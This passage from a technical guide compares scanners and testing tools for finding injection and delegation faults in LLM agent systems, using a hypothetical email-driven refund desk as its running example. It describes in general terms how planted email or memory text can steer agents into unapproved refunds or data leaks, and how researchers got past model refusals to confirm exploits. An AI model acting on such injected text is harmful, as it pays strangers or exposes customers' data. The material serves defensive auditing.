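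AgentRaft begins by statically building a graph with an edge from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could serve as the second's input. It compares the tools' data types to eliminate impossible pairs, then uses a language model to judge whether each remaining pair makes sense. The language model does most of the filtering in programs like the refund desk, where the types rule out very little because `read_mail` returns text and `query_orders` accepts text. In a manual check, 301 of the graph's 312 edges were correct, and 20 real edges were missing.

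AgentRaft then runs the agent on requests it has written, each meant to lead the agent along a path from a private source to an outside recipient. It tracks the data that reaches the recipient and has three language models vote on which of that data was necessary.

Lin and colleagues built and tested four agents with 121 functions from popular tools. Of 608 tool chains, 347 (57%) over-exposed data. The rate for individual requests was lower, at 38%, because each chain had five requests, any of which could over-expose data. When over-exposure occurred, about 65% of the data fields sent were unnecessary.

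The researchers tested only a selection of the 6,675 real tools mentioned in the abstract. All four agents used the same model, and the test data was artificial. The 57% figure shows that over-exposure is easy to produce with common tools, but it isn't an estimate of how many deployed agents have the problem.

AgentRaft's graph is less suitable for finding attacks because it keeps only the edges that a language model labels as logical. This filter might remove an edge from a customer's email to a database command, although that is the kind of edge an attacker would use. Auditors can use the filtered graph to look for over-exposure, but they should keep the removed edges when looking for injection.

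### Attacks that need several tools

Outside text may also pass through several tools before it causes harm. An agent might download a page, save it as a file and later run the file.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for these chains by working backward. It first analyzes each tool's code statically and marks the tool as a sink only if its inputs can reach the arguments of a high-risk function, such as one that runs a system command. AgentFlow's graph lacks this information.

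ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that could supply the dangerous input, either directly or indirectly, as when one tool writes data to a file, database record, search index or cache and another reads it later. This step could find links such as a shared attachments folder, which an auditor would otherwise have to add to AgentFlow's graph by hand.

The static step found 2,388 candidate chains in 20 popular open-source applications with 998 tools in total. The researchers then ran the applications and reproduced 365 separate vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool, so a scanner that examines tools one at a time could miss most of them.

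The 2,388 candidates yielded 365 vulnerabilities, but the rest weren't necessarily false, because several chains may lead to the same flaw and some attempts may have failed for other reasons. In a manually checked sample, 91.5% of the extracted chains were correct, but a correct chain only shows that data can flow from tool to tool.

Some of the attacks also assume a hostile user who gives the agent instructions directly. This assumption fits a public chatbot better than the refund desk, where strangers can only send email.

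Auditors shouldn't count a model's tendency to refuse as a guard in the graph. With direct test inputs, the models often refused or weakened the harmful request, and only 18.2% of the inputs produced the unsafe effect. After ChainFuzzer automatically varied the form of the inputs, 88.6% did.

### Looking for dangerous combinations

A simpler method looks for sets of tools that are dangerous together, without tracing paths. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025 as a preview feature of its scanner, MCP-scan. Snyk, the security company that acquired Invariant Labs, has offered it as an experimental option. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* describes the target as a combination of untrusted inputs, sensitive reads and public writes. When an agent has all three, text from a stranger could lead it to read private data and send it out.

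MCP-scan works from less information than the other analysers. According to Invariant Labs, it finds MCP servers in configuration files, connects to them and retrieves their tool descriptions. It doesn't need the agent's source code, so it can examine an installed product as well as a program under development. It sends the tool names and descriptions to the company's service for checking, which may be a problem for an organisation with confidential tools.

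This approach makes a very broad assumption about flow and works best for deciding which installations need a closer look. It comes from companies that sell agent security products, unlike the academic analysers.

The refund desk has the full combination because `read_mail` brings in strangers' text, `query_orders` reads customer records and `send_email` sends messages out. An employee approves every message, so the main risk is that the employee overlooks private data in a draft. MCP-scan might not report any of this, because two of the three tools are Python functions and the third appears in the source code, not in a configuration file. Snyk's description of the combination also doesn't cover the refund, because paying a stranger requires no sensitive read or public write. An auditor who searched only for data leaks would therefore miss the desk's most serious fault.

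## Choosing a scanner and running it on every change

A search for dangerous function calls could also miss the unapproved refund, unless its rules classify refunds as dangerous. A team should therefore decide which faults it most needs to catch, then choose a scanner that reads the evidence for them. That evidence may be in a function's code, a configuration file, the connections between agents or a written description of the agents' purpose.

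### What each kind of scanner reads

Pattern matchers search source code for risky patterns, such as passing text to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code. Bandit does this for Python and Semgrep for more than 30 languages. Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, adds rules for agent tools and prompts. Lucin also reads the code inside an agent's tools. These scanners suit a team whose agent tools run commands or database queries.

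Configuration scanners suit a team that installs agents and MCP servers made by other people. Snyk's *Agent Scan* checks MCP settings and skills for planted instructions and toxic flows. Audr works offline by default and groups related settings into attack chains. For instance, it reports an agent's loose permissions and a readable secret as one chain because a single planted instruction could exploit both.

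A team worried about delegation needs a scanner that recovers handoffs between agents. AgentFlow recovers the most detail, while Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz draw simpler graphs. Graph tools can produce more results than a team can review. AgentSecGraph, the analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, extracted 23,866 candidate operations from 65 repositories, or about 367 per repository. Because these are only places to examine, a team couldn't use the raw list to block changes.

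The remaining option is to have a language model read the code and compare it with a policy. Praxen, an open-source tool sponsored by the security company Exabeam, does this.

| Scanner | Inputs | Languages | Treatment of delegation | Output | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | Source code, MCP settings, credentials | Python; simple text patterns for JavaScript and TypeScript | One rule for communication between agents; follows no chains | Terminal, JSON, SARIF, Markdown | Version 0.18.2; last listed commit April 2026 |
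| Snyk Agent Scan | MCP settings, servers and skills | Any, since it reads descriptions | Dangerous tool combinations, but no handoffs in code | Risk-based report | Active in August 2026 |
| AgentFlow | Source code for five frameworks | Python | Handoffs, shared memory and guards | Graph and agent BOM | Research tool from July 2026 |
| Agentic Radar | Workflows for five frameworks | Python and n8n workflows | Transfers between agents | Graph and HTML report | Last listed update November 2025 |
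| Praxen | Written policy, source code, settings and logs | Any that the model can read | Compares handoffs with the policy | JSON, HTML, text | Version 0.7.8 |

SARIF is a standard file format for scanner results, which GitHub and the VS Code editor can display beside the affected line.

The date of the August change to Snyk's repository comes from Ecosyste.ms, and the April date for Agent Audit comes from Good First Issue's *HeadyZhang repositories*. Both sources are third parties, so the dates may lag behind the projects. A team should check for recent releases before adopting either tool, since a framework update can stop a scanner's rule from working without warning.

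Scanners under active development can change in ways that break a build. According to TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, version 0.6 replaced the scanner's issue codes with risk-based output, and Snyk plans to deprecate the 0.5 line. A build script that looks for the old codes would stop working after the upgrade, so the team should pin a version instead of always running the latest.

According to GearScope's hands-on review *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a team that won't send its tool descriptions to Snyk can use only the scanner's local inspection.

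The number of rules is a poor guide to choosing a scanner. Ecosyste.ms' *AgentAuditKit* lists 206 rules for that scanner, and the Agent Audit paper lists 57 for Agent Audit, but neither total shows whether any rule can follow a handoff. The totals also depend on how people count them. Agent Audit's package page gives 53 rules, which matches the paper's total after excluding four rules that don't belong to a single OWASP category.

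### Agent Audit's four scanners

Agent Audit sends each file to one or more of four scanners, which run in parallel. It then assigns each report a confidence level and merges duplicates.

| Scanner | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Python source | Untrusted values in dangerous operations, and user text inside system prompts |
| Secrets | All files | API keys, database connection strings and access tokens |
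| MCP configuration | Nine JSON and YAML formats, including those of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code | Unsafe servers and settings |
| Privilege | Python, JavaScript and shell scripts | Excessive rights on the computer that runs the agent |

Seven MCP rules check for broad file access, unverified servers, exposed secrets, missing sandboxes, missing authentication, unsafe tool schemas and too many servers. Four more check for supply-chain attacks: a tool whose name imitates one on another server, hidden instructions in a tool's description, injected arguments, and changes since an earlier scan.

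These rules are useful when a program keeps its server settings in a file. The refund desk defines its mail server in Python, so the MCP scanner would probably have nothing to read.

The five privilege rules detect background processes with high privileges, passwordless `sudo` access, the powerful Linux capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, access to the system's credential store, and commands run outside a sandbox. They don't check delegation, so none would compare Intake's permissions with Billing's. A separate rule, AGENT-002, covers excessive agent permissions, but the package page lists it as medium severity. By default, the scanner's GitHub Action fails a build only for high or critical findings, so an AGENT-002 finding would not stop a merge.

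Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score, separate from its severity. A score of at least 0.92 puts a finding in the BLOCK tier, 0.60 in WARN and 0.30 in INFO. Agent Audit suppresses anything lower. Findings inside a recognised agent tool start at 0.90 and those in ordinary functions at 0.55, before other adjustments.

This scoring can hide a fault when a developer moves code into a helper:

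```python
@function_tool
def query_orders(sql: str) -> str:
    return run_query(sql)

def run_query(sql: str) -> str:
    return str(db.cursor().execute(sql).fetchall())
```

Agent Audit's taint tracking stays within one function, so it can't follow `sql` from the tool to the helper. It could still flag the database call in `run_query` because it treats every function parameter as untrusted. But that finding would start at 0.55, which is only INFO, while the same line inside `query_orders` would start at 0.90.

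A type check could hide the fault completely. The scanner counts a call to `isinstance()` as a sanitiser and multiplies a finding's confidence by 0.20, which would lower 0.90 to 0.18. But `isinstance(sql, str)` accepts any SQL command, including one that deletes the orders table. A team should review suppressed findings for any tool that can change data.

The same limit prevents Agent Audit from tracing a delegation chain. The route from the stranger's email to a refund crosses two tools and two agents, and the framework makes the calls between them. According to the conference paper, Agent Audit has nine rules for identity and privilege abuse but only one for insecure communication between agents. It can therefore inspect the refund desk's individual tools, but another analyser has to trace the route between them.

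### The Agent Audit benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known faults and compared Agent Audit with Bandit and Semgrep. The counts for each group below are calculated from the percentages in their chart.

| Kind of fault | Faults | Agent Audit | Bandit | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and code execution | 19 | 19 | 11 | 9 |
| MCP and other components | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
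| Data and authentication | 14 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 42 | 40 | 11 | 10 |

Agent Audit found four times as many faults as Semgrep, but much of this lead came from faults in settings and credentials that the general scanners did not check for. For injection and code execution, which all three scanners cover, it found 19 faults to Bandit's 11. This smaller but still clear advantage is a better estimate of what a team would gain in ordinary Python code.

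Agent Audit also reported six false alarms, all from its MCP rules, while the other two reported none. The benchmark contains nine or ten real MCP faults (the paper gives both figures), so about 40% of the reports from those rules were wrong. A team might reasonably let the injection rules block a merge but send MCP findings to a reviewer first.

The researchers built both the scanner and the test, so the samples may favour problems they had already written rules for. Some of the published figures also conflict. The paper gives Bandit's recall, the share of faults it found, as 29.7% (11 out of 37), but using all 42 faults gives 26.2%. The paper also lists one fault as found by Bandit and no other scanner, but all of Bandit's detections are in a group where Agent Audit missed nothing. These errors are too small to change the ranking.

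None of the three groups tests handoffs, which is a larger gap for this purpose. The benchmark supports using Agent Audit to check tool code and settings, but provides no evidence that it can find missing permission boundaries.

Agent Audit is fast enough for a developer to run before every commit. It scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, compared with 5.94 seconds for Semgrep.

### Praxen and the written remit

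A graph can show that Intake may hand off to Notify, but not whether the shop wants it to. Praxen needs this intention in writing. Praxen's *Specification* calls the document a Worker Remit and requires it to cover the agent's mission, capabilities, constraints, permitted contacts, approvals and limits. Two rules for the refund desk could read:

```text
Human approval requirements
- Billing must not issue a refund until an employee has approved
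  the order and the amount.

Behavioural constraints
- Notify must not answer a question about an order until Billing
  has looked up that order.
```

Both rules describe something a reviewer can look for in the code. Praxen would have little to compare with a vague rule such as "Handle refunds carefully."

The analysis runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model reads the remit and the program, then marks each rule as verified, partly met, unmet, too vague, or impossible to enforce. It cites a file and line as evidence where it can. Ordinary scripts turn its findings into a JSON record and a readable report.

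Help Net Security's *Praxen* reports that the tool keeps all data local, which is true of its reports. But Claude Code connects to a model over the network, so the team should expect the code it reads to leave the machine. The specification also goes too far in claiming that a compromised agent can't interfere with Praxen because the two run separately. Praxen can read an agent's memory and logs, where a stranger may have planted text for the model doing the review. A clean Praxen report is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a path that a graph tool found.

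Results vary between runs because a model makes the judgements. Praxen's *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability* advises users to expect the number of findings at each severity to change by two or three. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 5, usually stays within 0.3 of its centre.

Scores may vary more for programs like the refund desk. The least stable scores among the project's 12 test programs came from a customer-service example for the OpenAI Agents SDK that uses handoffs but none of the SDK's guardrails. Praxen reports scores from 0.6 to 1.8 for the same code, depending on how much credit the model gave the example for the SDK's defaults. The main findings, including the unused guardrails, stayed the same.

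Results also depend on the model and the files scanned. According to Praxen's change log, the average score rose by 0.22 when the developers switched to a newer Claude model and began using the median of three runs. Aider's expected range moved from 1.1–1.8 to 1.8–2.4, although Praxen's instructions were the same. For Sweep, a coding agent, adding the folders with its web-request handlers raised the number of critical findings from about four to at least seven.

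The developers report that no critical theme disappeared in 36 runs. This is good evidence of repeatability, but they compared the runs with Praxen's own results, so the comparison doesn't measure how many faults the tool misses.

For a release decision, the project recommends doing three runs with identical inputs, reporting the median and range of the scores, and combining the findings. Each run takes eight to 15 minutes, so three sequential runs take 24 to 45 minutes, which is reasonable before a release but too slow for every commit. A team should investigate a critical finding that appears in only one run, but it would be unwise to block or approve a release because of a small change in the score.

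### A procedure for each change

The first scan is the baseline for later comparisons. The team should save the findings, the control graph, the permissions behind each tool, and the address of every MCP server with a hash of its tool descriptions. It should also record the scanner's version, since an upgrade can add or remove findings even when the program hasn't changed.

Agent Audit can compare a scan with a saved baseline and fail the build only for new findings. This lets a team start without fixing everything at once, but old faults then disappear from the routine reports, however serious they are. Somebody therefore has to review the baseline before the team accepts it, and each fault left in it needs the same treatment as any other exception.

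On each proposed change, the build system repeats the scan and blocks the merge if the change breaks one of these rules:

| Rule | What to compare | Change to the refund desk that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| No new unguarded path | The control graphs without their adequate guards | A developer turns off approval for outgoing mail |
| No wider scope | Each tool's operations and limits | A new payment key raises the refund limit from $50 to $500 |
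| No unknown server | Server addresses and the approved list | A developer connects Billing to a server nobody has reviewed |
| No incomplete scan | Scan errors and unresolved nodes | An SDK upgrade prevents the analyser from finding handoffs |

The comparison for new unguarded paths needs only a few lines of code:

```python
def open_edges(graph, guards):
    return {(a, b) for a, targets in graph.items() for b in targets
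            if a not in guards and b not in guards}

def reach(start, edges):
    seen, todo = set(), [start]
    while todo:
        node = todo.pop()
        if node not in seen:
            seen.add(node)
            todo += [b for a, b in edges if a == node]
    return seen

def new_unguarded(old, new, old_guards, new_guards, entry, privileged):
    before = open_edges(old, old_guards)
    after = open_edges(new, new_guards)
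    return {(a, b) for a, b in after - before
            if a in reach(entry, after) and reach(b, after) & privileged}
```

The function finds each new edge on an unguarded path from the entry point to a privileged tool. It compares paths because a developer can add a second route to a refund without changing the set of permissions. It also uses a separate list of guards for each version, so it raises an alert when a guard becomes inadequate, even if the guard's node remains in the graph.

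The second rule needs permissions data from the database and the payment service. A build system shouldn't hold administrator credentials for either, so it is safer to have a scheduled job export the data to a file that the build can read.

Teams will sometimes have to release a program with a known fault. Agent Audit's settings can ignore a rule in chosen folders and record the reason, but its documented example has no owner or expiry date. It also exempts a whole folder, which would cover any similar fault that somebody adds there later. A separate file can make the exception narrower:

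```yaml
- path: Intake -> Billing -> issue_refund
  reason: The coded refund check is not ready
  temporary_limit: The payment service rejects refunds over $50
  owner: Head of payments
  expires: 2026-11-15
```

The owner should be someone who can arrange the repair, and a different person should approve the exception. Once the exception expires, the build system should block the next release but still allow unrelated merges. Blocking all work would pressure people to extend the expiry date without reading the entry.

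Some changes never pass through the build system. For example, the company that runs the mail server could add a tool, or an administrator could widen a database role. A daily job should fetch the current tool list and permissions, compare them with the saved copies and start a full rescan if anything differs. For a server as important as the shop's mail server, the program should not use new or altered tools until somebody has reviewed them.

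AgentAuditKit has `pin` and `verify` commands for detecting such changes. Agent Audit's inspection command could help with local servers, but Zhang and colleagues describe it only for servers that communicate through standard input and output. The refund desk's mail server is remote, so the shop would need another tool or a short script. Inspecting a local server starts its program, so if the server comes from an unknown developer, the job should run in an isolated container.

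### Adding a handoff from Intake to Notify

Suppose a developer notices that Billing adds nothing to simple messages, such as a question about opening hours. She lets Intake hand these directly to Notify by changing one line:

```python
intake = Agent(name="Intake", instructions="...",
               tools=[read_mail], handoffs=[billing, notify])
```

The graph gains three edges between the two agents, one each for binding, control and data, which brings the total from 28 to 31. Intake could already reach Notify through Billing, so its permissions don't change. Every outgoing message still needs an employee's approval.

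Now suppose she also sets `require_approval` to `"never"`, because employees complain about approving routine replies. The table compares the two versions of her change.

| Check | Handoff only | Handoff, with approval turned off |
|---|---|---|
| New handoff in the graph | Alert | Alert |
| New unguarded path | No alert | Alert: mail can go out without approval |
| Intake's reachable authority | No alert: still 5 permissions | No alert: still 5 permissions |
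| Intake's unguarded authority | No alert: still 4 permissions | Alert: rises from 4 to 5 |
| Unguarded excess for a delivery question | No alert: still 2 permissions | No alert: still 2 permissions |
| Wider scope or unknown server | No alert | No alert |
| Agent Audit | Probably no alert | Uncertain: it has a rule for missing human approval, which may not read this setting |
| Praxen, with the remit above | Likely alert: Notify can answer before Billing looks up the order | The same alert; losing the approval breaks neither rule |

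The unguarded excess doesn't detect the loss of approval because the formula subtracts every permission the request needs, and answering a delivery question requires `mail.send`. It is a good measure for finding unnecessary authority, but it can't detect when a necessary permission loses its guard. The merge rule should use the path comparison instead.

Praxen misses the same loss because the remit requires approval for refunds but doesn't mention mail. The shop would have to add a rule requiring an employee to approve every message.

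The first version of the change deserves a review even though it breaks none of the four merge rules. Previously, every case had to pass through Billing before Notify could draft a reply. With the new handoff, a stranger could write that the shop had promised a $400 refund, and Notify could draft a confirmation before anyone looked up the order. The employee might approve it, assuming Billing had checked the details as usual.

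The shop can check this expectation by deleting Billing from the graph and searching for a path from Intake to `send_email`. The original program has no such path. After the change, the search finds Intake → Notify → approval → `send_email`, and the build system can flag the change for review.

A request can pass through Billing without a call to `query_orders`, since the model could skip the lookup. If the shop wants to keep the direct handoff, ordinary code should attach the order record to each draft about an order and reject any such draft that lacks one. Questions about opening hours could then go straight to Notify, and the employee would see the actual order before approving a message about a refund.

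## Confirming findings and estimating what was missed

When a scanner or merge rule reports a path, someone has to check whether it is a real fault. The team also needs to estimate roughly how many faults the scanner missed, because a short report can come from a safe program or from a scanner that overlooks most problems.

### Three levels of evidence

A report can support claims of very different strength. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* separates three of them:

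- A **security-sensitive operation** is code that may have an effect worth protecting, such as the line in `issue_refund` that contacts the payment service.
- A **security-critical behaviour** is a sensitive operation together with evidence of how an agent can influence it and what protects it.
- A **vulnerability** is a behaviour that an attacker can exploit to cause real harm in the deployed program, despite its protections.

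Three versions of the refund tool's code show why finding the operation isn't enough:

```python
# Version A: the model chooses the amount
pay(order_id, amount)

# Version B: the program replaces the model's amount
amount = 5.00
pay(order_id, amount)

# Version C: the program checks the model's amount
if amount <= 50:
    pay(order_id, amount)
```

A search for payment calls gives the same result for all three versions. But in version B an email can influence only the order number, not the amount, and in version C a stranger can get at most $50 at a time.

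The refund desk works like version A. Its graph has an unguarded path from a stranger's email to the payment call, which is good evidence of a security-critical behaviour. Whether this is also a vulnerability depends partly on the payment service. If the service refunds only the card that paid for the order, a stranger who has bought nothing can't profit, but could still cost the shop money by getting other people's orders refunded. The auditor has to ask about the service's rules because the program's source code doesn't contain them.

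### Static evidence from 67 repositories

AgentSecGraph, the analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, took about 51 minutes on a laptop to search 67 open-source repositories with 37,542 source files. For each of the 23,866 candidate operations it found, it looked for evidence of what influences the operation and what protects it.

| Evidence | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A source that may influence the operation | 9,821 | 41.15% |
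| A possible guard | 3,075 | 12.88% |
| A recognised agent-framework construct | 749 | 3.14% |
| Explicit evidence of privileges | 0 | 0% |

The last row matters most for a delegation audit. These programs do have privileges, but AgentSecGraph records only those it can recover from the source code, and its current rules recovered none. An auditor still has to add the privileges from the deployment data.

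Some of the 87% of operations without a visible guard may still be protected, because AgentSecGraph mostly follows values near the operation and can miss a check elsewhere in the program. Its coverage also varies by type of operation. It found a possible source for 84% of operations that write files but only 11% of calls to external tools. Those calls are the largest category, with 5,344 operations, and only 1.4% of them had a visible guard. An approval setting in another file may protect some of the rest.

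The researchers then reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions, sometimes with a harmless stand-in for the outside effect. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was pending disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on use that ruled out a vulnerability under the tested conditions, so reproducing a worrying behaviour isn't enough to confirm one. The researchers chose which behaviours to reproduce, so 1 in 22 isn't an estimate of how often sensitive operations are vulnerable.

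A smaller test measured how much context the graph preserves. It used nine cases from two repositories, with five facts about each: the operation, its effect, the source that influences it, the trust boundary it crosses and the state of its guard. The graph kept 41 of the 45 facts (91.1%), while a simpler graph kept 18 and a plain list of operations kept nine.

In all four lost facts, reviewers had recorded that no guard was present, and the graph has no node for an absent guard. Losing these facts lowers the score only slightly, but it matters a great deal to an auditor looking for authorisation gaps, because the missing guard is the fault. Without such a node, nobody can tell whether a reviewer looked for a guard and found none or never looked. A graph for delegation audits should therefore record "no guard found", with the date and the reviewer's name.

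The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and nine cases are too few to support a general claim. The 91.1% figure measures how much information the graph keeps, not how many vulnerabilities it finds.

### Checking AgentFlow's reports by hand

Wang and colleagues checked 100 of the risks that their analyser, AgentFlow, had reported through its prompt-to-tool query. Two of them read the source code behind each risk and judged 73 of the reports correct.

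In 25 of the 27 errors, the path from the prompt to the tool was real, but AgentFlow had misclassified what the tool could do. Thirteen of these tools only read files, seven made read-only database queries, and five were calculators that accepted restricted input. The reported path was therefore real in at least 98 of the 100 reports. A team can probably remove most such false alarms by recording each tool's effects accurately, which a delegation audit requires anyway.

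The reviewers counted file reads as false alarms even when the path led outside the intended folder, but whether reads are harmless is debatable. Lv and colleagues found that MetaGPT, an open-source system of cooperating agents, could read files outside its workspace, a fault that received a CVE identifier. If all 13 file reads and all seven database queries counted as risks, AgentFlow's precision would rise from 73% to 93%.

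At the refund desk, `query_orders` is read-only, but a customer's address it returns could still end up in an email to a stranger. So a team should decide which reads count as faults before it measures a scanner's accuracy.

The reviewers also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report from AgentFlow. Nine of them had a risk that AgentFlow had missed. The main causes were dynamic tool binding, custom orchestration, custom wrappers around commands or groups of tools, and LangGraph's own ways of binding tools and state.

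### Why 9% isn't the miss rate

Nine percent of the agents that AgentFlow did not report turned out to be risky. Its miss rate, the share of risky agents it failed to report, can be much higher because unreported agents may greatly outnumber reported ones.

Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents with privileged tools, and the scanner reports 50 of them once each. Applying the two rates from the audit gives:

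> True reports: 50 × 0.73 = 36.5
>
> Missed risks: 950 × 0.09 = 85.5
>
> Recall: 36.5 / (36.5 + 85.5) ≈ 30%

The scanner would miss about 70% of the risky agents, even though a reviewer who checked an unreported agent at random would find nothing wrong 91% of the time.

Recall also depends on how many agents the scanner reports. With the same two rates and other invented numbers of reports, the results are:

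| Agents reported, out of 1,000 | True reports | Missed risks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.5 | 85.5 | 30% |
| 200 | 146 | 72 | 67% |
| 500 | 365 | 45 | 89% |

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of privileged agents in their collection, so nobody can calculate AgentFlow's actual recall from the audit. The sample is also small. Even if it was random, nine risks in 100 agents is consistent with a true share of roughly 5% to 16%. In the first example, recall would be 43% at the low end of that range and 19% at the high end.

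A company with many agents can estimate its scanner's recall by counting the privileged agents and reviewing a random sample of the unreported ones. If reviewers check 100 agents and find no missed risk, about 3% of the 950 unreported agents, or some 28, could still have one. For a single program, reading the code of every unreported agent that has a privileged tool is better. At the refund desk, the query reports Billing, and Intake has no privileged tool of its own, so only Notify remains to check.

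Published recall figures need the same care. Liu and colleagues ran their testing tool, AgentFuzz, on 20 open-source agents with 828 sensitive call sites. It found 34 vulnerabilities, and they report a recall of 97.14%, or 34 out of 35. They built the set of 35 mainly from what AgentFuzz and an older tool, LLMSmith, had found. AgentFuzz found all ten of the vulnerabilities that LLMSmith did, and the set would normally leave out any that both tools missed.

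A manual check of 83 unreported call sites is more informative. Users couldn't influence 78 of them, effective sanitisers protected four, and one was a vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed. If the same rate held across the roughly 794 unreported sites, with one vulnerability per site, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten and its recall would be closer to 78%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single missed case, but it includes faults that neither tool found.

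AgentSecGraph lists 344 operations in two repositories as a reference set, but reports no recall figure because reviewers hadn't finished labelling the operations.

### Testing paths by running the agent

Testing can show that a reported path works in practice. Lv and colleagues argue that static analysis alone can't determine whether a model will reach a dangerous tool or whether the program's guards will stop it. Their tool, AgentLens, takes paths from a graph of the program, runs the agent in a controlled environment and checks for a security violation. The researchers defined what counted as a violation before the audit, and experts reviewed the results.

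| Agent | Components with a possible weakness | Paths tested | Vulnerabilities validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

Audits averaged about 40 minutes per agent, so a team could run one before each release. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have CVE identifiers. The researchers haven't published details of the other 32, so those are harder for outsiders to verify. Goose had more than half of the suspect components but only 12 of the 70 paths, so the number of suspect components in a program is a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

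Two of the published faults in Aider are relevant to delegation. In one, instructions planted in a repository's README file could pass from the model that plans changes to the model that edits the files. In the other, Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web address, but never checks whether the address belongs to an internal service. A graph of the second path would contain a confirmation step, and an auditor who assumed the step was adequate would wrongly dismiss the finding.

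Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 publicly known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and it found 15 with no false alarms. This test measures recall better than one built from a tool's own findings, but with only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. The researchers chose only vulnerabilities that they could reproduce on Linux and that had clear consequences. The language model inside AgentLens may have seen some of them in training, although the same model working alone found none in one attempt and two in each of two others.

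### Weighing tests against static analysis

The strongest evidence for testing comes from comparisons with other tools. Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens, AgentFuzz and the static scanner Agent Audit on two programs and counted the vulnerabilities that manual inspection confirmed:

| Program | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit's zero on Langflow is surprising because it found 40 of 42 faults in the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for it. Each team's tool did best in that team's own comparison. The two tests also count different kinds of faults. The benchmark includes exposed credentials and unsafe server settings, which can be faults even if no test run triggers them. Lv and colleagues looked for faults that cause harm during execution. They dismissed some of Agent Audit's reports because the "credentials"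 were dummy keys in test files.

AgentFuzz may have been at a disadvantage on Aider. Its developers evaluated it on agents with web services, whereas Aider runs in a terminal. AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains to sensitive operations in Aider, but none of its 30 starting tests reached one.

The paper doesn't report whether the three vulnerabilities Agent Audit found in Aider were among the eight AgentLens found, so the comparison doesn't show that AgentLens found everything the other tools did. If there was no overlap, Aider had at least 11 vulnerabilities and AgentLens missed three of them.

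Static analysis without tests can produce far more false alarms than real findings. Of the call chains that LLMSmith's static stage reported in Liu and colleagues' 20 agents, ten were real vulnerabilities and 332 were not. In many of the false alarms, users could not control the values that reached the sensitive operation.

But AgentLens also depends on static analysis, because it tests paths from a graph that it builds from source code and configuration. If the graph lacks the handoff from Intake to Billing, no test will follow it. When Lv and colleagues removed the graph and its paths, AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider. Their results support adding tests to static analysis rather than replacing it. Wang and colleagues also recommend using the graph to identify risky paths and tests to confirm which ones an attacker can exploit.

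Paths on which AgentLens found no vulnerability may still be unsafe. In five repeated runs on Aider with the same graph, four runs found seven vulnerabilities each and one found eight, so those four each missed at least one vulnerability that another run found.

The vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed in its manual check needed two interactions in the same session, because the program stored the attacker's text during the first and used it in a sensitive operation during the second. A test that sends the refund desk only one email would likewise miss how text left in `case-notes` affects a later case.

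A vulnerability can be exploitable even if the model refuses during a test. Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 34 vulnerabilities AgentFuzz found were exploitable, but in 14 cases they first had to get past the model's refusals or the instructions in its prompt. They observed that agent developers often rely on such instructions even where a check in code would work.

### Which findings to check first

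A team that can't test every path needs an order of priority. AgentLens scores each path by its severity and length:

> Priority = 0.7 × (severity / highest severity) − 0.3 × (length / greatest length)

Severity is the total score of the weaknesses on the path, minus a penalty for longer paths, which are usually harder to trigger. This ranking suits someone who wants to confirm as many vulnerabilities as possible in a few hours, but it can place delegation faults too low.

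Suppose the unapproved refund has a severity of 9 on a path with four components, and another fault has a severity of 7.5 on a path with two. If 9 is the highest severity and four is the greatest length, the refund scores 0.40 and the other fault about 0.43, so the team would test the less serious fault first. Delegation makes paths longer, and reviewers who check one component at a time are already likely to overlook long paths. It is safer to rank findings by possible harm and their guards, and to use length only to break ties.

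The following order is a synthesis for delegation audits:

| Priority | Kind of finding | Example at the refund desk | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside text can reach an action that is hard to reverse, with no guard | Billing issues a refund | Limits at the payment service |
| 2 | Outside text can reach a reversible action, with no guard | Billing changes an order | The database role, and whether staff can restore old values |
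| 3 | A guard exists, but nobody has tested it | An employee approves outgoing mail | Whether the employee sees the final text and recipient |
| 4 | Only trusted people can start the path | None at present | Which permissions those people already have |

Until somebody checks unknown permissions and unresolved connections, the team should rank them by the worst effect they could plausibly have. Checks that take only a few minutes, such as querying the mail server for its current tools, are worth doing first because the results may change the rest of the ranking.

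The team should also group findings that the same repair would fix. A check inside `issue_refund` would protect every path to that tool, so ten reports about ten prompts may need only one investigation. Scanners' confidence scores help the team choose between similar findings, but a low score shouldn't move a possible payment fault to the bottom of the list.

### What it takes to close a finding

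The evidence for closing a finding has to match the reason for closing it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* distinguishes four kinds of evidence, and each answers a different question about the refund desk:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program contains the path or guard | Billing's tool list includes `issue_refund` |
| A stand-in for the real operation | The program makes the call with particular values | A fake payment function records the order and amount |
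| A run in isolation | The outside effect occurs | The payment service's test account issues a refund |
| A pair of runs | The guard prevents the effect | The refund succeeds with the guard off and fails with it on |

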